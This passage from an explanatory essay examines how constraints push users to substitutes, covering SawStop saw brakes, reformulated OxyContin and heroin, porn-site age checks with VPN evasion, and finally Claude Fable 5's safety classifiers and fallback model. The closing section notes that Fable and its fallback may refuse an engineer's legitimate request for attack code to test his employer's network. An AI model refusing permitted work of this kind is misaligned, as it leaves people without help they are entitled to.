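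Many people who spend $3,000 on a cabinet saw work with wood for a living or spend much of their free time doing so, and they can expect to use the saw for 20 years or more. SawStop's sales are weak evidence of what someone who wants a $150 saw to lay one floor would do. Cheap saws without the brake stayed on the market, so that buyer never had to choose between paying for the brake and going without a saw. SawStop's success also did not noticeably reduce injuries nationally. Emergency departments treated an estimated 30,100 blade injuries in 2010 and 30,000 in 2021.

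### Why the brake found buyers

The most obvious reason is that the brake usually protects the buyer's own fingers. In the first section's inequality, the private safety benefit is large and the share of blocked uses is close to zero. Most buyers still choose a saw without the brake, though CPSC's figures imply that almost all of them should want it. SawStop's cheapest saw costs about $760 more than the cheapest bench saw and would prevent more than $3,000 in injury costs.

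Buyers may have good reasons. Pain and suffering, which CPSC values using jury awards, makes up 69 percent of its injury costs, and health insurance pays many of the medical bills. The estimate is also an average, so it overstates the benefit to someone who uses a saw twice a year. But they may also underestimate the risk. Many woodworkers told CPSC that users should rely on common sense, although a careful person can still lose a finger when the wood jerks back or a glove catches on the blade.

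The brake doesn't interfere with ordinary cutting, which probably matters more than these figures suggest. Table saws also come with a plastic or metal blade guard that protects the user's fingers and adds little to the price, but it blocks the user's view and has to come off for certain cuts. In the trade group's analysis of 299 accidents, 35 percent involved saws with the newer, modular guard, and more than half of those users had removed it before they were hurt. Injured users are not typical, since people who leave the guard on have fewer accidents. Still, many owners will remove even a guard that came with the saw if it gets in the way of their work.

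Some buyers choose saws for other people. Woodworker's Journal's *SawStop Reaches 50,000-Shipped Milestone* reported that the company's customers were evenly spread among professionals, hobbyists, industry and schools. When a school buys the saw, a student who would prefer an ordinary one has no say. A school or factory with hundreds of users can also expect an accident sooner or later, while a hobbyist can hope never to have one. CPSC estimates that an injury requiring a hospital stay results in more than $200,000 in medical costs and lost work, enough to buy over 30 of SawStop's most expensive cabinet saws. Fear of being sued would be a natural motive for schools and factories, but the sales breakdown doesn't record motives. That fear can't explain all the sales, because hobbyists bought the saws too.

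### Lawsuits over saws without the brake

People injured on ordinary saws have sued the makers for leaving the brake out. The best-known case is Osorio v. One World Technologies, over a Ryobi saw. Gass testified that the brake would add less than $150 to the price and that Ryobi could have licensed it in 2000. In 2010 a federal jury in Massachusetts awarded Carlos Osorio $1.5 million, and an appeals court upheld the verdict the next year.

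The industry did not adopt the brake after the verdict. One such award cost less than even the low end of the trade group's estimate for redesigning a company's saws, so a maker could rationally keep its old designs unless many more plaintiffs won. Insurers might have changed that calculation. One maker told Israel and colleagues that it could not get liability insurance unless its saws met the voluntary standard written by UL, a safety testing organization. UL proposed adding a brake requirement to its standards in 2015 and 2016, but both ballots failed.

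### The dispute with Bosch

In March 2015 the German company Bosch announced a competing saw, the REAXX. It also detected skin, but it used a small explosive charge to push the blade below the table. The blade survived, and each $100 cartridge worked twice, so a false positive cost the owner much less than on a SawStop.

That July, SawStop asked the U.S. International Trade Commission to block imports of the REAXX. In September 2016, a commission judge found that Bosch had infringed two SawStop patents but not two others, according to the commission's record. The commission banned the saw in January 2017 and refused to modify the order in 2019 (*Notice of Commission Determination to Deny a Petition for a Modification Proceeding*, 2019).

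Gass said in a statement on the ban that Bosch had left his company no alternative (SawStop). He had a point, since the prospect of a patent had helped fund an invention that the large makers turned down. But the patents also kept a rival safety saw off the American market, where it might have pushed prices down. The REAXX was due to sell for $1,499, more than SawStop's bench saw at the time, so any savings would have come later.

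### The proposed federal rule

CPSC granted Gass's petition in July 2006 but lost its quorum four days later, and it did not begin work on a rule until 2011. It proposed one in 2017 and a revised version in November 2023. The rule would have required every new table saw to limit the cut to 3.5 millimeters in a test like the one described above, by whatever method the maker chose.

CPSC estimated that blade injuries cost society $3.97 billion a year and that the rule would bring net benefits of $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion a year. The net benefit figures are somewhat too high because CPSC assumed that the technology would prevent 90 percent of the harm but used the figures for 100 percent in its final calculation. Correcting this gives net benefits of about $1.1 billion to $2.1 billion a year.

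The modular blade guard raises a more serious doubt. A CPSC study of 2017 injuries found the risk about seven times higher on saws that did not meet the current guard standard. If so, new saws were already much safer than old ones, and a brake would have far fewer injuries to prevent. CPSC conceded that the rule's benefits might then not exceed its costs. It gave the study little weight because total injuries had not fallen as the new guards spread. That objection is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why the study found such a large difference in risk.

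Opponents of the rule focused on price, monopoly and choice. CPSC expected the cheapest bench saws to more than double in price, to $400 or more, and total sales to fall by 17 to 50 percent. Some people would keep worn-out saws or use other tools that might be more dangerous. In *Advocacy Comments on CPSC’s Proposed Safety Standard for Table Saws* (2024), the SBA Office of Advocacy, the federal office that speaks for small businesses, called CPSC's analysis of the effect on small firms deficient. The office had earlier suggested letting makers sell saws without the brake if they also offered one with it, much as New Jersey now requires of gun shops.

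Some woodworkers who defended free choice owned a SawStop. Their argument is stronger for saws than for guns, because a person who buys an ordinary saw mostly endangers his own hands, but it is weaker when an employer buys the saw and a worker uses it. Consumer Reports' *CR comments to CPSC on table saws SNPR* (2024) supported the rule, noting that about 87 people a day needed emergency treatment.

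In February 2024 SawStop tried to answer the monopoly objection by pledging to give up a patent that opponents had called their main obstacle, but only once the rule took effect (SawStop, 2024). Richard Trumka, a CPSC commissioner, called this "an incredible gift to the public", according to HBSDealer's *Drama over table-saw safety*. That May, SawStop sued Felder, an equipment maker whose system pulls the blade away before a hand touches it. CPSC had cited that system as evidence that SawStop would face competition. In *Table Saw Lawsuit Underscores SawStop’s Intention to Act as a “Gatekeeper”*, two other commissioners, Feldman and Dziak (2024), noted that the company owned more than 100 patents and had offered to give up one. They had reason to be suspicious, since a rival could still have faced a lawsuit over the others. But two of SawStop's patents had already expired by late 2023, and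 the objection will weaken as more do.

In August 2025, CPSC's acting chairman, Peter Feldman, announced that the agency was dropping the rule along with several others. He called them "Costly, Unsupported, and Anti-Competitive", according to *Facts About CPSC’s Proposed Table Saw Rule*, a page by the makers' trade group, the Power Tool Institute. Consumer advocates warned of more amputations, according to ConsumerAffairs' *CPSC drops key safety rules on table saws, off-road vehicles*. CPSC formally withdrew the rule on September 29, 2025, and would have to publish a new proposal to try again (Federal Register (2025)). The agency looks unlikely to do so soon, as it was still cutting old regulations under Feldman in September 2026 (CPSC (2026)).

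## Reformulated OxyContin and the move to heroin

When a constrained version replaces a product people already depend on, some of them may move to something more dangerous than what they had. A woodworker who turns down SawStop's brake, by contrast, can buy an ordinary saw and be no worse off than before. In August 2010 Purdue Pharma replaced its painkiller OxyContin with a version that was harder to misuse. Misuse of OxyContin fell, but the US heroin death rate more than tripled over the next four years, and economists have found strong evidence that the new tablet caused much of the rise.

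OxyContin contains the opioid oxycodone and relieves pain for 12 hours. Purdue introduced it in 1996, promoted it heavily for chronic pain, and in 2007 pleaded guilty to misleading users about the risk of addiction. Annual sales exceeded $3 billion by 2010, according to *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018). Many people took the drug without a prescription or for the high.

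### Why the change makes a good test

Purdue stopped shipping the old version on August 5 and shipped only the new one from August 9. It gave no public notice, so users had little chance to stock up. No other company could legally sell the old tablet. Its share of OxyContin prescriptions was down to 7 percent by January 2011 and less than 1 percent by December. *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (Evans, Lieber and Power, 2018) notes that the price stayed the same.

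The new tablet relieved pain as well as the old one, so it blocked almost nothing that most patients wanted from it, just as airbags block almost nothing that drivers want to do. It blocked much of what people who misused OxyContin wanted, although it didn't prevent every kind of misuse and some users found ways around it. For them, the unconstrained rival was heroin, an illegal drug with similar effects.

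The effect of the new tablet is hard to isolate, mainly because the tablet changed in every state at once, while governments were also acting against painkiller misuse in other ways. States were setting up databases to track prescriptions, and Florida was closing clinics that sold opioids freely. A simple comparison of deaths before and after August 2010 would include the effects of these measures too.

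### Comparing states by earlier misuse

Alpert and colleagues reasoned that if the new tablet pushed people toward heroin, heroin deaths should have risen most where OxyContin misuse had been most common. They took state misuse rates for 2004 to 2009 from a federal household survey and compared them with records of all US deaths from 1999 to 2013. The misuse rates ranged from 0.26 percent of people in Illinois to 1.15 percent in Rhode Island.

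Before 2010, a state's rate of OxyContin misuse was almost unrelated to its heroin death rate, and heroin deaths followed the same trend in states with high and low misuse. These trends began to diverge in 2011. By 2013, each additional percentage point of earlier misuse was associated with about 2.5 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people, a large difference given that the average rate had been about 1. OxyContin misuse fell by nearly half in the states where it had been most common and rose slightly where it had been rarest.

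The result held up when the researchers changed the sample or the measure of misuse, though its size varied.

| Version of the analysis | Extra heroin deaths per 100,000 in 2013, per point of earlier misuse |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.5 |
| Without Florida | 2.7 |
| Without Florida, Kentucky and West Virginia | 2.2 |
| Western states only | 2.7 |
| Misuse measured in 2004–05 only | 2.7 |
| Misuse measured in 2008–09 only | 1.3 |

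The last estimate is the weakest, which the researchers attribute partly to noise in a single survey round. Other checks also suggested that the new tablet drove the rise in heroin deaths. Misuse of painkillers in general did not predict a rise in these deaths once the analysis took OxyContin misuse into account. Heroin prices did not fall faster in the states with more OxyContin misuse, and cocaine deaths showed no similar pattern during these years.

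Alpert and colleagues estimated that without the reformulation, the national heroin death rate would have risen by only 21 percent between 2010 and 2013, instead of 101 percent. They therefore claim that the reformulation may explain as much as 80 percent of the increase. They had to predict what would have happened in a state with no OxyContin misuse, and no such state existed. Zhao and Sun (2026), in *OxyContin reformulation and drug-related-arrest rates, property-related crimes, child maltreatment*, put the average misuse rate at 0.57 percent. The lowest state rate, in Illinois, was nearly half that, so nearly half of the estimated effect comes from extending the trend to misuse rates lower than any state's. The reformulation probably caused a large part of the rise, but 80 percent is best read as an upper estimate.

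### When heroin deaths began to climb

Evans and colleagues looked for the dates when trends in oxycodone supply and heroin deaths changed. They took monthly or quarterly national figures and, for each possible date from 2009 to 2011, fitted one curve to the data before it and another to the data after it. They treated the date at which the two curves differed most clearly as the most likely turning point. Oxycodone shipments stopped rising in the third quarter of 2010, and prescriptions among people with private insurance stopped rising that August. Heroin deaths began to climb steeply in September. None of the seven other opioids that the government tracks showed a significant downturn that quarter, though one would expect them to if doctors had simply become more cautious about opioids.

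A turning point within a month of the reformulation is surprisingly fast, because pharmacies still had some of the old tablets. But the method detects a change in the rate of growth, which could have begun with a few users and then spread.

Evans and colleagues also considered the crackdown in Florida, which had received a quarter of the country's oxycodone shipments in 2009. Most of its measures took effect in the second half of 2011, too late to explain the initial rise in heroin deaths. Between August 2010 and the end of 2014, those deaths multiplied by 3.5 even in states with little connection to Florida's clinics, compared with 4.5 in states whose residents had used them. The researchers concluded that the crackdown could explain at most a quarter of the increase in the second group.

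### Cheap heroin

Heroin had been getting cheaper for decades. A gram of pure heroin cost more than $3,000 in 1981 and less than $500 in 2012, after adjusting for inflation. Mexican suppliers had also moved into suburbs and rural areas, where some delivered to customers who ordered by phone. Wilson Compton of the National Institute on Drug Abuse and his colleagues argued in 2016 that neither reformulated OxyContin nor other painkiller policies were the main cause of the heroin epidemic, because heroin use had begun to rise before 2010.

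The gradual rise in heroin deaths from 2007 does not explain why they suddenly accelerated in 2010. The price of heroin fell only slightly between 2010 and 2012. For that to account for the rise in deaths, each 1 percent drop in price would have had to increase heroin use by more than 15 percent, which is implausible.

Cheap heroin helps explain why the reformulation did so much harm. Delivery to suburban customers made switching easier for people who would never have looked for a street dealer. Evans and colleagues tested this explanation by dividing the states into four groups, based on whether their oxycodone shipments and heroin death rates were above or below the median before the reformulation. Heroin deaths accelerated most in the states that were high on both. In the other three groups, deaths from heroin and other opioids combined grew more slowly after the reformulation than before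 it. That slowdown was significantly greater in states with high oxycodone shipments but low heroin death rates than in states that were high on both. The reformulated tablet may therefore have saved lives where heroin was hard to find.

### Deaths from all drugs

Nationally, neither study found that the new tablet reduced total overdose deaths in its first few years. Evans and colleagues say that a heroin death replaced each opioid death the tablet prevented, but this claim is stronger than their statistics support. Their results are consistent with one-for-one replacement, but also with a modest net benefit or harm. Alpert and colleagues also could not determine the net effect, because deaths from prescription opioids had already been rising faster in states with more OxyContin misuse.

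The number of people misusing opioids probably fell. Recreational use of painkillers declined by about 17 percent between 2010 and 2014, and painkiller misusers still outnumbered heroin users by about ten to one. Fewer people may also have started misusing opioids. Evans and colleagues accept that this could eventually reduce deaths, but they roughly estimate the long-run benefit at only about 120 lives a year, compared with more than 10,000 heroin deaths in 2014.

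Later research suggests that the long-run effect was harmful. Powell and Pacula (2021), in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, extended the comparison of states to 2017. According to NBER's summary of their findings, *The Enduring Impacts of OxyContin Reformulation* (2020), states with more OxyContin misuse before 2010 first had a sharp rise in heroin deaths. From about 2013, they also had a larger rise in deaths from fentanyl and similar synthetic opioids. Deaths involving both cocaine and an opioid also rose more in these states, as did total overdose deaths. The researchers infer that new demand for heroin enlarged the illegal drug markets, which then supplied fentanyl.

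This explanation is plausible, since a dealer with more heroin customers has more people to sell fentanyl to. But the longer after 2010 the comparison runs, the more other differences between the states could have affected the results. The evidence for a shift to heroin in the first three years is considerably stronger than the evidence that the reformulation caused the later fentanyl deaths.

Zhao and Sun used the same kind of comparison to look for harms other than overdoses, examining eight outcomes up to 2019. They reported increases in drug arrests and car theft, but not in burglary or child maltreatment. Arrests depend partly on how actively the police pursue drug users, and when a study tests eight outcomes, one apparent effect could easily be due to chance. Zhao and Sun also cite a study that found no significant effect on how many people started using heroin. Deaths could still have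 risen if people who already used both OxyContin and heroin came to rely more on heroin.

### How regulators judged the new tablet

Three parties petitioned the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to find that Purdue had withdrawn the old OxyContin for reasons other than safety or effectiveness, which would have allowed other companies to sell generic copies. The FDA ruled against them in April 2013. Its *Determination that the OXYCONTIN (Oxycodone Hydrochloride) Drug Products* (2013) explains that the old and new versions had the same therapeutic benefits but that the old one was easier to misuse, so its benefits no longer outweighed its risks. Laboratory tests had shown that the new tablet was harder to tamper with. Studies of actual users, the agency wrote, "suggest, but do not confirm" a reduction in the kinds of misuse the new tablet was meant to prevent.

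The patent on the old version expired on the day the FDA announced its decision, according to a Bloomberg report quoted by Healthcare Packaging. The ruling therefore kept a more easily misused drug off the market and also protected Purdue from cheap copies. The company said it was gratified. The FDA compared the new tablet only with the old one in its notice and did not discuss whether users had moved to heroin, although heroin deaths had been rising quickly for more than two years. Considering heroin might not have changed the decision, because bringing back the old version in 2013 would not necessarily have drawn anyone away from heroin and could have attracted new users.

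In September 2020, the FDA asked outside advisers to assess four studies it had required Purdue to carry out. MDedge, a medical news site, reports that 20 advisers thought the reformulated tablet had meaningfully reduced the kinds of misuse it was designed to prevent, while seven disagreed and one abstained. Only two thought it had reduced opioid misuse overall, and one thought it had reduced overdoses.

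These votes reflected the studies fairly well. Among nearly 67,000 assessments of people seeking or being considered for addiction treatment, the kinds of OxyContin misuse that the new tablet targeted had fallen by up to 52 percent relative to other opioids. But a study of insurance claims covering almost a million patients found no evidence of an effect on overdoses. Even for the drop in misuse, few advisers rated the evidence as better than moderate, partly because doctors were becoming more cautious about opioids in the same years. FDA staff thought it unclear whether the tablet had benefited public health overall, according to Pink Sheet's *OxyContin Reformulation Reduced Abuse Via Non-Oral Routes But Not Overall Abuse*.

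Canadian policymakers debated whether to require such formulations by law. *Reframing the Overdose Crisis* describes one of the main objections, that most opioid deaths in Canada did not involve the kinds of misuse the new tablet prevents. A mandate could not have prevented those deaths, even if nobody had switched to heroin.

### Measuring harm across every substitute

Purdue could truthfully say that people misused OxyContin less. But whether the reformulation made people safer also depends on any harm that users suffer or cause with whatever they use instead. If demand for the blocked use is strong and the substitute is more dangerous, a constraint can work as designed and still increase total harm.

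Whether a new tablet reduces deaths depends on how many people switch to another drug and how dangerous that drug is. Evans and colleagues estimate that 0.15 percent of people who misuse painkillers die of an overdose each year, compared with 0.5 percent of heroin users. If a new tablet led 10,000 people to stop misusing painkillers, it would prevent 15 deaths a year. But if 3,000 of them moved to heroin, 15 of those would die each year, cancelling the gain. Total deaths would rise if more than 30 percent switched.

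Theodore Cicero and Matthew Ellis asked people in treatment how they had responded to the new OxyContin. A third had replaced it with other drugs, and 70 percent of that group had chosen heroin. Only 3 percent had stopped misusing drugs altogether. So roughly two thirds of those who gave up OxyContin moved to heroin, about twice the break-even share. At that rate the reformulation would cause 33 deaths for every 15 it prevented.

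This is probably too pessimistic. People in treatment tend to have more severe addictions than other users, and misusing the old OxyContin was probably more dangerous than misusing the average painkiller, so stopping would have saved more lives. Surveys also miss many heroin users, which makes heroin look deadlier than it is. Studies of actual deaths suggest that the lives saved and lost roughly canceled out in the first few years. Even that is a poor result, given that the reformulation cut OxyContin misuse by about 40 percent.

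Alpert and colleagues conclude that governments should either treat addiction, which reduces demand for every opioid, or restrict the substitutes along with the original drug. The results from the four groups of states give some support to the second idea, because the new tablet seems to have done better where heroin was scarce.

### Why addiction makes this an extreme case

A person who is dependent on opioids becomes ill without them. In the first section's inequality, this makes d, the loss from a blocked use, very large, so even a high switching cost may not stop her from switching. People who want to visit a pornography website that checks ages, or ask a chatbot something it refuses to answer, can find other websites or modified AI models. But many of them can give up without much suffering, so a smaller share should switch.

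Heroin was also deadlier than the drug it replaced. In other markets the substitute may be weaker or less dangerous, and a constraint can then reduce total harm even if most of the blocked users switch to it. The people who died because of the switch from OxyContin were also nearly all users themselves. When the blocked use mainly endangers other people, one determined person who switches can matter more than thousands who give up, so the share of users who switch is a poorer guide to the harm.

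Purdue also changed a product that many people already depended on. A constraint present from the start may keep some people from forming the habit at all. Alpert and colleagues therefore suggest that abuse-deterrent tablets could do more good in countries where opioid misuse is only beginning.

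## Age checks on pornography websites

Someone who meets an age check on a pornography website can open another site in seconds, usually for free, whereas people who switched from OxyContin to heroin had to find a dealer and risk arrest. Since 2023, half of the US states and the United Kingdom have required these checks, but many sites have ignored the rules. Several studies have tracked where users went.

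### What the laws require

Louisiana's age-verification law took effect on January 1, 2023, and most later state laws copied it. It requires websites where more than a third of the material is pornographic to confirm that each visitor is at least 18, for example with government-issued identification or through a commercial verification service. Asking visitors to tick a box isn't enough. A site that breaks the law can be sued for damages and, since August 2023, can face state penalties of up to $5,000 a day. By January 2026, 25 states had active laws (Liu and Scheffler, 2026, *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations*). The Supreme Court upheld the Texas version 6–3 in June 2025.

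Britain's Online Safety Act requires pornography sites to use a method that is "highly effective" at telling children from adults. The duty has applied to sites that publish their own pornography since January 2025 and to sites that host users' uploads since July 25, 2025. The communications regulator, Ofcom, lists seven methods that can meet the standard, including face scans that estimate age, photo identification and credit card checks. Ofcom published its first evaluation of the rules, *Report on the use of age assurance*, in July 2026.

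### How the largest sites responded

Pornhub, the world's most visited pornography site, stayed open in Louisiana, where it could use a check that told it only whether a visitor was an adult. In nearly every other state with an age-check law, it blocked all visitors. The next two largest sites, XVideos and XNXX, belong to a Czech company and kept operating without checks. They relied on state laws being hard to enforce against a foreign company, although Florida has since sued them.

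More of the large sites complied in Britain. By June 2026, 64 of the 100 most popular pornography services had age checks, including all of the top ten, and another ten blocked British visitors. Pornhub introduced checks in July 2025 but stopped accepting new British registrations in February 2026.

### What people searched for

Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, studied the American laws using Google Trends, which reports how common a search term is in each state on a scale where 100 is the term's peak. They preregistered their hypotheses and methods in mid-2023, after examining Louisiana but before most of the other laws took effect. This limited their freedom to choose a method that suited the results.

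No single state is a good stand-in for Louisiana, so the researchers built a synthetic one from a weighted mix of other states. They chose the weights that best reproduced Louisiana's searches in the 52 weeks before its law. For searches for Pornhub, the mix was about 31 percent Alabama, 16 percent Oklahoma, 15 percent Maryland, 15 percent Illinois and 13 percent Delaware, with five other states making up the rest. The estimated effect is the average, over the weeks after the law began, of

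Y_t − Σ w_j·Y_jt

Here Y_t is Louisiana's search index in week t, Y_jt is the index in state j, and w_j is that state's weight. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to one.

For the full set of states, whose laws began on different dates, the researchers used a related method. They estimated the trends shared by states without laws and how closely each state with a law had followed those trends before its law began. They then projected what searches in that state would have been without the law. The table shows how actual searches differed from the projections over the first three months.

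| Search term | Change in index points | Percentage change | Alternative analyses that agree on direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pornhub | −33.8 | −51% | 98% |
| XVideos | +27.9 | +48.1% | 98.6% |
| VPN | +13.3 | +23.6% | 80.9% |
| Porn | +3.5 | +4.3% | 100% |

A virtual private network (VPN) can make a user appear to be in another state or country. The last column covers 800 alternative analyses of each term, with different methods, dates and groups of states. The few that disagreed all counted from the day a law passed instead of the day it took effect. The journal version, *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (2026), gives the same estimates for Pornhub, XVideos and VPNs.

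Each search term has its own scale, so XVideos' gain in points can't be compared directly with Pornhub's loss. Pornhub had drawn about three times as many searches as XVideos, so the percentages imply that 300 searches for Pornhub and 100 for XVideos without the laws would become 147 and 148 with them. XVideos gained about a third of what Pornhub lost, and combined searches for the two fell by about a quarter. But the two sites made up only about 40 percent of the market, so some of the lost searches may have gone to other sites.

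Searches are an imperfect measure of visits. Worldwide, the two were closely correlated (0.84 for Pornhub and 0.81 for XVideos), but a block can weaken that correlation. A user who knows that Pornhub is blocked in his state may stop searching for it and reach it through a bookmark and a VPN. Google may also attribute searches made through the VPN to another location.

Searches for VPNs show interest, but not how many people used one. In *Unintended Consequences of Age Verification Laws* (2025), George Ford found that the rise in these searches lasted about 20 weeks. People may have lost interest, or they may have stopped searching because they had installed a VPN. Google Trends also doesn't show users' ages, so adults, whom the laws were never meant to stop, could account for most of the fall in searches for Pornhub.

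### What people did on their own devices

*Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) avoided some of these problems by using browsing records from about 550,000 American computers and phones. The owners had agreed to install tracking software, which recorded visits even when the device was using a VPN. The researchers compared devices in states where Pornhub closed with devices in states where it stayed open, before and after each closure.

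Of every 100 hours that people had spent on the 25 most popular pornography sites, about 50 were on sites that later restricted access and the rest were on sites that never did. Of the 50 hours on restricted sites, about 30 stayed there, presumably through VPNs, 10 moved to sites without restrictions, and 10 stopped. The VPN figure is inferred from the time people still spent on the restricted sites, so it includes some time from people who passed an age check legally or only saw a notice that the site had closed.

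Time on Pornhub fell by 54 percent, close to the 51 percent fall in searches. But the browsing data show more switching than the search data, partly because this study counted XNXX and other sites as well as XVideos. About half of the time that restricted sites lost went to rivals, and time on all pornography sites fell by only 8 percent.

The sample leaves out private browsing, and 87 percent of the devices were desktop or laptop computers, although most people watch pornography on phones. It also contains no minors' devices, and the indirect evidence about minors conflicts. Users aged 18 to 24 cut back less than those aged 25 to 44, which suggests that teenagers might also find ways around the block. But time on pornography sites fell more on computers in homes with children than in homes without.

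### Traffic and children's visits in Britain

British visits to pornography sites fell by a third in the three months after the July 2025 deadline for age checks, according to PC Pro's *The VPN hunt is on* (2026), which cites Ofcom. The Independent's *UK porn site traffic plunges since age checks* reported that VPN use surged at the same time. Traffic counts can miss British users whose VPNs make them appear to be abroad, so viewing probably fell by less than a third.

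Ofcom also examined traffic estimates for 58 services up to January 2026. Average daily visitors fell sharply at the sites that had introduced checks and stayed broadly stable at the 17 that had not. Ten of those 17 grew, and one went from nearly 10,000 daily visitors to about 25,000. The 17 sites cannot have absorbed most of the lost traffic, but users could have gone to thousands of others.

Unlike the American studies, Ofcom's evaluation includes direct evidence about children. Software on the devices of a panel of 8- to 14-year-olds recorded their visits between October 2025 and March 2026. In a month, 8 percent visited a pornography service, and half of these children visited only sites with age checks. Eighty-seven percent of all the visits lasted less than 30 seconds, which suggests that many children left when they reached an age check.

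Other children kept visiting pornography sites, and nearly half of the 257 services that the panel visited had no checks. One 14-year-old boy visited only Pornhub in an earlier round of the study, before the checks began, but visited 25 services in the later round. Five children visited pornography sites in both rounds. Their visits to Pornhub fell from 122 to eight, but four of them visited more services than before. These figures are weak evidence about older teenagers, who may be better at getting around the checks. In a separate survey of 11- to 17-year-olds, only 5 percent said they had used a VPN to reach content or features meant for older people, though others may have done so without admitting it.

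### Can enforcement catch up?

Ofcom presents these as early findings. It says that checks work on individual sites but "not yet" across the sector, because users move to sites without them. It is responding with more enforcement, giving priority to sites that are gaining users because they lack checks. If those sites comply too, users will have fewer sites without checks to move to.

By July 2026, Ofcom had opened investigations covering 88 sites, and 73 percent had responded by adding checks or blocking British users. It had fined seven providers a total of £4.38 million. In September it fined another provider £700,000 for having no checks and £30,000 for ignoring a request for information. The site then introduced checks, Ofcom (2026) reported. Later that month Ofcom began investigating whether Pornhub's checks met the law (Ofcom). In December, CaraComp's *Age Verification Laws* (2026),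 a blog post by a face recognition company, reported that Ofcom had fined four providers £875,000.

The response rate is good, but the 88 sites are less than half a percent of the roughly 20,000 that the act probably covers. Ofcom does not have to reach all of them if a few attract most of the diverted users. But so far, new rivals seem to have grown faster than Ofcom has dealt with them. The number of top-100 services with checks fell steadily in the first half of 2026 as sites without checks became more popular.

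Search engines may offer a quicker remedy. In Ofcom's tests, a third of the first-page results for general pornography searches on Google, and more than half on Bing, led to sites without age checks or blocks. Search engines must minimize children's exposure to pornography but do not have to check users' ages. Google and Microsoft have agreed to look for solutions with Ofcom. Moving such sites down the rankings would make it harder to switch to them for anyone who doesn't already know their addresses.

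American enforcement has been weaker. In August 2025, Georgia Tech researchers crawled the million most popular websites from Texas, Georgia and New York and found that compliance among adult sites was still low.

### The cost to lawful adults

The digital rights group EFF opposes the laws because they restrict lawful speech and endanger every user's privacy and anonymity. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's technical report *Age Assurance Online* (2026) explains that the most common systems require users to give a verification company either identifying details or an image of their face. Users then have to trust the company with this data, and a leak could reveal that they watch pornography, which many people would find far more damaging than a leaked shopping record. The report adds that more private methods exist and are becoming easier to find.

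An identity check therefore burdens an adult even when it works perfectly and lets him in. In *Measuring User Responses to Online Age Verification Mechanisms Through A Deceptive Experiment*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how many adults would refuse. They told 1,635 participants that they had to prove their age before watching clips from R-rated films, and randomly assigned each participant a verification method. The checks were fake and collected no identity documents or photographs.

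When the check only required ticking a box, 99 percent of participants completed it. That fell to 86 percent with an email-based check, 51 percent with a face scan and 23 percent with government identification. Promising to use the data only for the check and then delete it raised the figure for government identification to 27 percent, which was not a statistically significant difference. Some participants may not have cared much about the clips. People visiting a favorite site might be more willing to complete a check, but they might also be more embarrassed to identify themselves.

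Figures from pornography sites are even lower. At xHamster, a large site, 6 percent of visitors attempted an age check and half of those succeeded, according to the Free Speech Coalition's *Appendix: About Age Verification Data*. The coalition, the industry's trade group, has fought the laws in court, so it has reason to publicize bad results.

Louisiana is a more neutral test because Pornhub stayed open there, with an age check that protected anonymity unusually well. Searches for the site still fell by about 35 points, as much as the average across all states with age-check laws, and Pornhub had left nearly all of those states. One state is weak evidence, but it suggests that even a fairly private check can drive away about as many users as closing the site.

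Checks also wrongly flag some adults as possible minors. Ofcom recommends that face scans use an age threshold well above 18, so an adult who looks young has to prove his age another way. On the pornography services Ofcom analyzed, an average of 65 percent of users who completed a check passed. The rest presumably included children and young-looking adults, in unknown proportions.

### When only some sites obey

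Most of the terms in the first section's inequality drop out here. The sites are free and offer similar videos, and an adult gains no safety from proving his age. He will leave if the check bothers him more than finding another site would, so even a minor nuisance can make him leave. The same would be true of AI users asked for identification if an equally good model were available without it. The seat belt interlock was a much greater nuisance, but it came on nearly every new car, so a driver couldn't avoid it by choosing another brand.

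Uneven enforcement also penalizes the companies that obey. Ofcom found that many pornography services with checks had lost revenue as well as visitors, especially those that depend on advertising. A site loses less by adding checks if its rivals must add them too.

A rough calculation from the American browsing data suggests that sites that ignore the law weaken it more than VPNs do. Of every 100 hours of viewing, 10 stopped and 30 are now spent through VPNs. If VPNs stopped working but the same sites kept ignoring the law, those 30 hours might split evenly between switching to such sites and stopping, as the other lost hours did. The total that stopped would then rise from 10 to 25. If instead every site restricted access but VPNs still worked, people might keep up 60 percent of their viewing through VPNs, as they did on the restricted sites, and 40 hours would stop. Both totals are probably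 too high, because VPN users are likely to be the most determined and new sites without checks would keep appearing.

Pornhub's owner, Aylo, wants phones and computers to verify a user's age once and then pass the result to every adult site. This could stop people from using VPNs to avoid checks, but Brown and colleagues point out that users could still switch to sites that don't comply.

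## Claude Fable 5: a leading model sold with strict safeguards

Claude Fable 5, an AI model that the American company Anthropic released on June 9, 2026, had unusually strict safeguards but also ranked first in several independent tests of AI models. Its users therefore had more reason to put up with a constraint than visitors to a pornography site, who lose little by leaving. Many users complained about the safeguards in the first weeks. Anthropic kept the same basic design for the models that followed, and one of them, Fable 5.2, still ranked first in November.

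### One model in two versions

In April 2026 Anthropic released a model called Claude Mythos Preview only to a small group of organizations that defend critical software. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic feared criminals would use it for cyberattacks. In June the company released the model's successor in two versions. It gave the same partners Claude Mythos 5, with the security safeguards lifted, and put the constrained version, Claude Fable 5, on general sale. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a safety document, both versions have the same weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves.

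The difference is Fable's safety classifiers, separate AI systems that check for dangerous uses. Anthropic said at launch that they covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training another model on Fable's answers. When a classifier triggers in Anthropic's apps, a less capable model answers instead, and the user sees a notice of the switch. This fallback model was at first Claude Opus 4.8. Developers who connect their own software to Fable get a refusal unless they have set up a fallback.

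A fallback gives users less reason to split their work between products. In the first section's example, where a free rival is worth 80 and switching costs 10, splitting becomes worthwhile once the constraint blocks 12.5 percent of the user's tasks. If a fallback worth 75 handles the blocked tasks, moving them to the rival would gain the user only 5 even if every task were blocked, which is less than the switching cost. But the fallback helps only if it answers, and Opus has its own safeguards. Both models may refuse an engineer who needs attack code to test his employer's network.

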